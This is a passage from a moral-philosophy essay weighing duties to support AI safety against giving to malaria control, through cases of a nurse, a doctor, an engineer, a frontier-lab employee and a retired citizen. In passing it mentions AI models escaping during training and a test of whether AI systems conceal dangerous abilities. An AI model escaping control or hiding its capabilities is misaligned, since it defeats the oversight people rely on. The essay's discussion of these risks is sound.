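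Some people also find the demand itself excessive. If an enormous future is at stake, every evening with friends is time not spent protecting it. One can defend friendship as a way of staying productive, but that is a bleak reason to have friends, and it fails if the danger is only a few years away. Expecting the future to be bad doesn't remove the demand either, since one could then be just as obliged to improve it. This demand resembles Cullity's Extreme Demand with larger numbers, and Murphy's limit applies to it just as it applies to famine relief. Pummer's limit might not hold if one person's help were important enough, but the nurse's gift has a one in two billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

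### Whether other good work depends on AI going well

The friend has an argument that doesn't require anyone to be a longtermist. A catastrophe could undo whatever good people do. *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) imagines a man who thinks that only art makes life worth living. If everyone dies, there will be no more art, so he has a reason to reduce the risk of extinction. The same goes for someone who cares most about health, justice or friendship. By this dependence argument, the nurse ought to deal with AI first, because an AI catastrophe would kill the children she has saved.

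Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. A child saved by a bednet might have 65 years left to live. If the catastrophe would come tomorrow, the risk reduces the expected value of saving him by a tenth. If it would come in thirty years, he stands to lose 35 of his 65 years, which reduces the expected value by about 5 per cent. At worst, then, the risk raises the effective cost of saving a life with bednets from $5,500 to about $6,100. Two grants for the same malaria medicine can differ in cost-effectiveness by more than that. For the risk to make bednets ten times less cost-effective, the catastrophe would have to be at least 90 per cent likely.

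The friend has also counted these children already. They are among the 8 billion people he multiplies by the reduction in risk, so he can't add them again as a special reason for the nurse. She has saved perhaps eight children in ten years. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point would save an expected 0.08 lives among those eight.

Dependence does give her a reason to want somebody to prevent the catastrophe, just as a surgeon has a reason to want somebody to keep the hospital's power on. A surgeon who heard that there was a 10 per cent chance of a long blackout this year might well ask the managers what they were doing about it, but she wouldn't conclude that her operations were pointless or retrain as an electrician.

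Slow work could lose more. A project to develop a new malaria vaccine by 2050 could lose close to the full tenth, because a catastrophe before then would end the project before it helped anyone. It could lose even more if AI goes well, since AI systems might produce the vaccine first. A donor who expects rapid progress in AI therefore has some reason to prefer bednets to slow research, however likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

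The friend needs a further premise to show that the causes are not comparable. He could claim that future people count, that there will be a great many of them if we survive, and that their lives will be good. This could make preventing extinction far more valuable without making saving a child any less so. He would still have to show that the nurse's gift lowers the risk by enough, which takes him back to the cost of each death averted. *Existential risk as common cause* accepts something like this argument, but says it makes reducing the risk the most important thing to do only if extinction is fairly likely, fairly soon, and we can do something about it.

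The friend could instead claim that protecting the conditions for everything else always comes first, however small the threat to them. That would separate the causes completely, but it is hard to believe, because deflecting an asteroid with a one in a billion chance of hitting the Earth would then take priority over every hospital.

*Existential risk as common cause* also lists people who can ignore its argument, including egoists, people who think their duties to those close to them come first, and people who are far more than 99 per cent confident that nothing can affect the risk. It adds Kantians, because they supposedly honour values in their own conduct and don't try to promote them. This exempts Kantians too easily, since anyone who has other people's happiness as an end has a reason to prevent their deaths.

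### One more helper in a larger field

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, and that the world had spent around $50 million on it in 2020. In its 2026 strategy, it says that "only a few thousand people" work on the problem, compared with millions on more conventional social issues. The two counts may not cover quite the same jobs, but the field has clearly grown. If it has 3,000 people, each costing $150,000 a year including offices and computing, it now spends about $450 million a year.

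This growth probably makes each newcomer less valuable. If every doubling of the field lowers the risk by the same amount, each newcomer now does a little more than an eighth as much good as before, because doubling the field takes 3,000 people instead of 400. But the work may have become more useful in the meantime, since researchers now have real escapes to study and governments are still writing the laws. One more good official may achieve more in 2026 than one more researcher did in 2022.

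In places, the shortage also seems to be more of people than of money. Koehler (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now*, reports that 80,000 Hours has grown to 50 staff, has eight jobs open, and counts staff capacity among its biggest bottlenecks. An employer advertising jobs has a reason to say this, and one organisation isn't the whole field. But if it is typical, a person with the right skills can contribute more than the nurse's £3,500. *Existential risk as common cause* argues that if the organisations had no use for more money, most people would be free to concentrate on something else, because most are neither technical researchers nor willing to work in government.

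### The doctor

A doctor runs children's clinics in northern Nigeria for half of what she could earn at home. Suppose her work saves 100 children a year who would die if she left, or 2,000 over the next twenty years. She would save as many people, in expectation, by lowering the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in four million. The commenter mentioned earlier supposed that a typical AI safety researcher lowers existential risk by 31 in a million over a career, about 125 times as much. If she believed this and expected to be a typical researcher, premise 3 would be false for her even if she counted only people now alive.

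She has good reasons to doubt it, since the 31 millionths is a guess, she would be joining a more crowded field, and she has spent fifteen years learning paediatrics. A consequentialist would tell her to make the best estimate she can and choose the work it favours. On most other views, she may stay even if the estimate favours moving. Moving would change nearly everything about her working life, so Pummer's Feature Choice View gives her a very strong permission to stay. Murphy would probably say that fifteen years on half pay is already more than her share. So AI safety remains optional for her even if premise 3 is false. She may also have promised the clinics that she would stay until they found a replacement, and she can't keep that promise by doing good elsewhere.

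The conclusion could change if someone offered her AI safety work that used her existing knowledge. 80,000 Hours includes biological threats made worse by AI among its priorities, and a health ministry might want a doctor with experience of epidemics to plan for them. She would still be protecting people from disease, so the two jobs would have more in common and her permission to refuse would be weaker. If the ministry's job would also save far more people and pay at least as well, preferring her clinics might not be a good enough reason to refuse.

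### The malaria donor

The nurse can't use the doctor's excuse about skills, because AI safety organisations can spend her money as easily as a malaria charity can. Her case depends on premise 3, and the published estimates don't settle it. One comment on *Existential risk as common cause* uses Lewis's model to put the cost of saving a life now by reducing existential risk at $100,000, compared with $3,500 for malaria nets. Another cites an estimate of between $3 and $1,000 for AI safety. Malaria nets are almost thirty times more cost-effective by the first estimate, while AI safety is at least three times more cost-effective by the second, and possibly more than a thousand times.

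If she has looked into it and still has no clear ranking, she may go on buying bednets. Nearly everyone discussed here could accept that, although Singer would want her to give more. A convinced longtermist with the same income and standing order might be in a different position. If he is confident that AI safety is far better and has no particular attachment to fighting malaria, Pummer would say he does wrong by choosing bednets. Sinclair would say that choice isn't wrong merely because it does less good.

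The friend could help the nurse most by giving her a specific grant to consider. Suppose a small team needs $50,000 to finish a test of whether AI systems conceal dangerous abilities. Experts she trusts think the test is important, and the large funders have turned it down because they lack the staff to assess small grants. That might be enough for her to rank it above bednets. She would also need to check that no other funder would pay for it if she didn't.

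### The engineer

A machine-learning engineer works for a company that predicts when lifts will break down. He earns $180,000 and gives $18,000 of it to malaria control. Like the doctor, he could work on AI safety, but he would need months of retraining rather than the years she would need. He would still write code and run experiments, probably in a similar office, so the Feature Choice View protects him less than it protects her. He could say that he would have to take a pay cut, and he would be right to count that as a sacrifice.

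He can also test premise 3 easily by applying for a job. If five organisations turn him down, he has decent evidence that his donations do more good than his labour would. If one offers him $170,000 for work that its other candidates couldn't do, his labour would clearly do more good than his donations, and he would give up little by accepting. Pummer would then find it hard to excuse him for declining, unless he cares a good deal about lifts or his colleagues. Even so, his talent doesn't give anyone a right to his work.

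Premise 1 could also fail for him. *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (Matuschak, 2023) describes how this can happen to someone who doesn't work for an AI company. Matuschak had long regarded AI risk as "someone else's problem", like nuclear non-proliferation. Then he began to have ideas for products using large language models, and wondered whether designing them, or even talking about them in public, would make the problem worse. If so, he might be obliged to stop, which could more or less end his career, but he had not made up his mind.

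His question doesn't depend on how much he gives away, because a duty not to make a danger worse is not a duty of beneficence. The size of the contribution to the danger still matters. A lift company that buys a little access to a language model gives its developer some revenue and perhaps a good advertisement, but this seems unlikely to change the probability of a catastrophe, so the engineer can reasonably treat his duty concerning AI as one of beneficence. If he instead built software that let AI agents run for weeks without supervision, and sold it to anyone who wanted it, he would have to show that it was safe, and donating $18,000 a year wouldn't help him do that.

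### The employee

Premise 1 is false for many of the duties of a frontier AI company's employees. Suppose one of them builds the practice tasks on which her company trains its models to hack, and gives half her salary to malaria control. Her donations don't reduce her duty to make sure the models can't escape during training. Murphy's limit doesn't reduce it either, because that limit applies to beneficence and not to risks she imposes on other people. A consequentialist could in principle weigh the lives she saves against the lives she endangers, but would still ask why she doesn't both donate and take the precautions. A colleague who runs the canteen has no say over the models, so his position is close to the nurse's, except that he should report any danger he comes across.

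What she must do outside her own job is less clear, and an open letter from July 2026 is a good test case. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Over 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it a day after it appeared, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. As Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for preparations in case a slowdown becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now.

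They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that does so alone falls behind. An employee can often say, with some justification, that refusing a piece of work would achieve nothing because a colleague or a competitor would do it. This is a poor excuse for not signing the letter, which is an attempt to solve that problem. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. A public list of names is a good way to create common knowledge, which people have when everybody knows something, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on.

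Signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) takes a few minutes, but it may have other drawbacks. akrolsmir's copy shows that 267 of the 1,134 people on the list on 28 July, nearly a quarter, had signed anonymously. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may just have disliked publicity. The fear was probably less justified at some companies than at others. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment. An employee who can sign anonymously risks very little at any of them.

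So if she thinks the letter would do some good, her donations are a very weak reason not to sign it. Stohr might ask whether refusing would show indifference to the people at risk. Pummer could allow her to refuse only if even a few minutes were too much to ask after everything she has given, and she would also have other duties to consider.

She may have better reasons for refusing to sign. The signatories disagree with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panic. An employee who shares his doubts but not his conclusion can refuse in good conscience because she thinks the letter is mistaken, whether or not she has ever given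 to malaria control.

### The citizen

A retired teacher who gives to malaria control reads about the letter and wants to know whether she ought to do something similar. She can't sign it, since it is only for employees of frontier AI companies, but she could write to her legislator in support of it or sign a public petition she agrees with. She should check what a petition asks for before she signs. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, for example, makes a much stronger demand than the employees did. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

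Her duty comes from other people's need, so premise 1 is true of her. Because signing a petition takes nothing away from malaria control, her case depends mainly on premise 4. Maskivker's argument about voting also applies here if the contribution would be useful.

Writing a letter in support of an AI safety law may be one of the best uses of a retired teacher's hour. Suppose 100,000 letters together had a one in a hundred chance of bringing about a law that lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. They would save 8,000 lives in expectation, or 0.08 lives per letter. Doing that much good with bednets would cost about $440, and few retired teachers could do more good with an hour. If the chance were only one in ten thousand, each letter would do as much good as $4.40 spent on bednets, and she could reasonably give an extra $5 to a malaria charity and spend the hour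 in her garden.

Murphy and Pummer would let her skip the letter on the same conditions as the surveyor. A strict consequentialist would ask what else she would do with the hour. All of them would change their advice if the law were bad. Jecker and colleagues' warning about conflicts of interest applies because a law on the pace of AI development could also protect the companies that are already ahead. It would help her to read a summary of the bill by someone who doesn't work for any of those companies. If she decides that the bill would make people less safe, she has no duty to support it, and she might write to her legislator with that concern.
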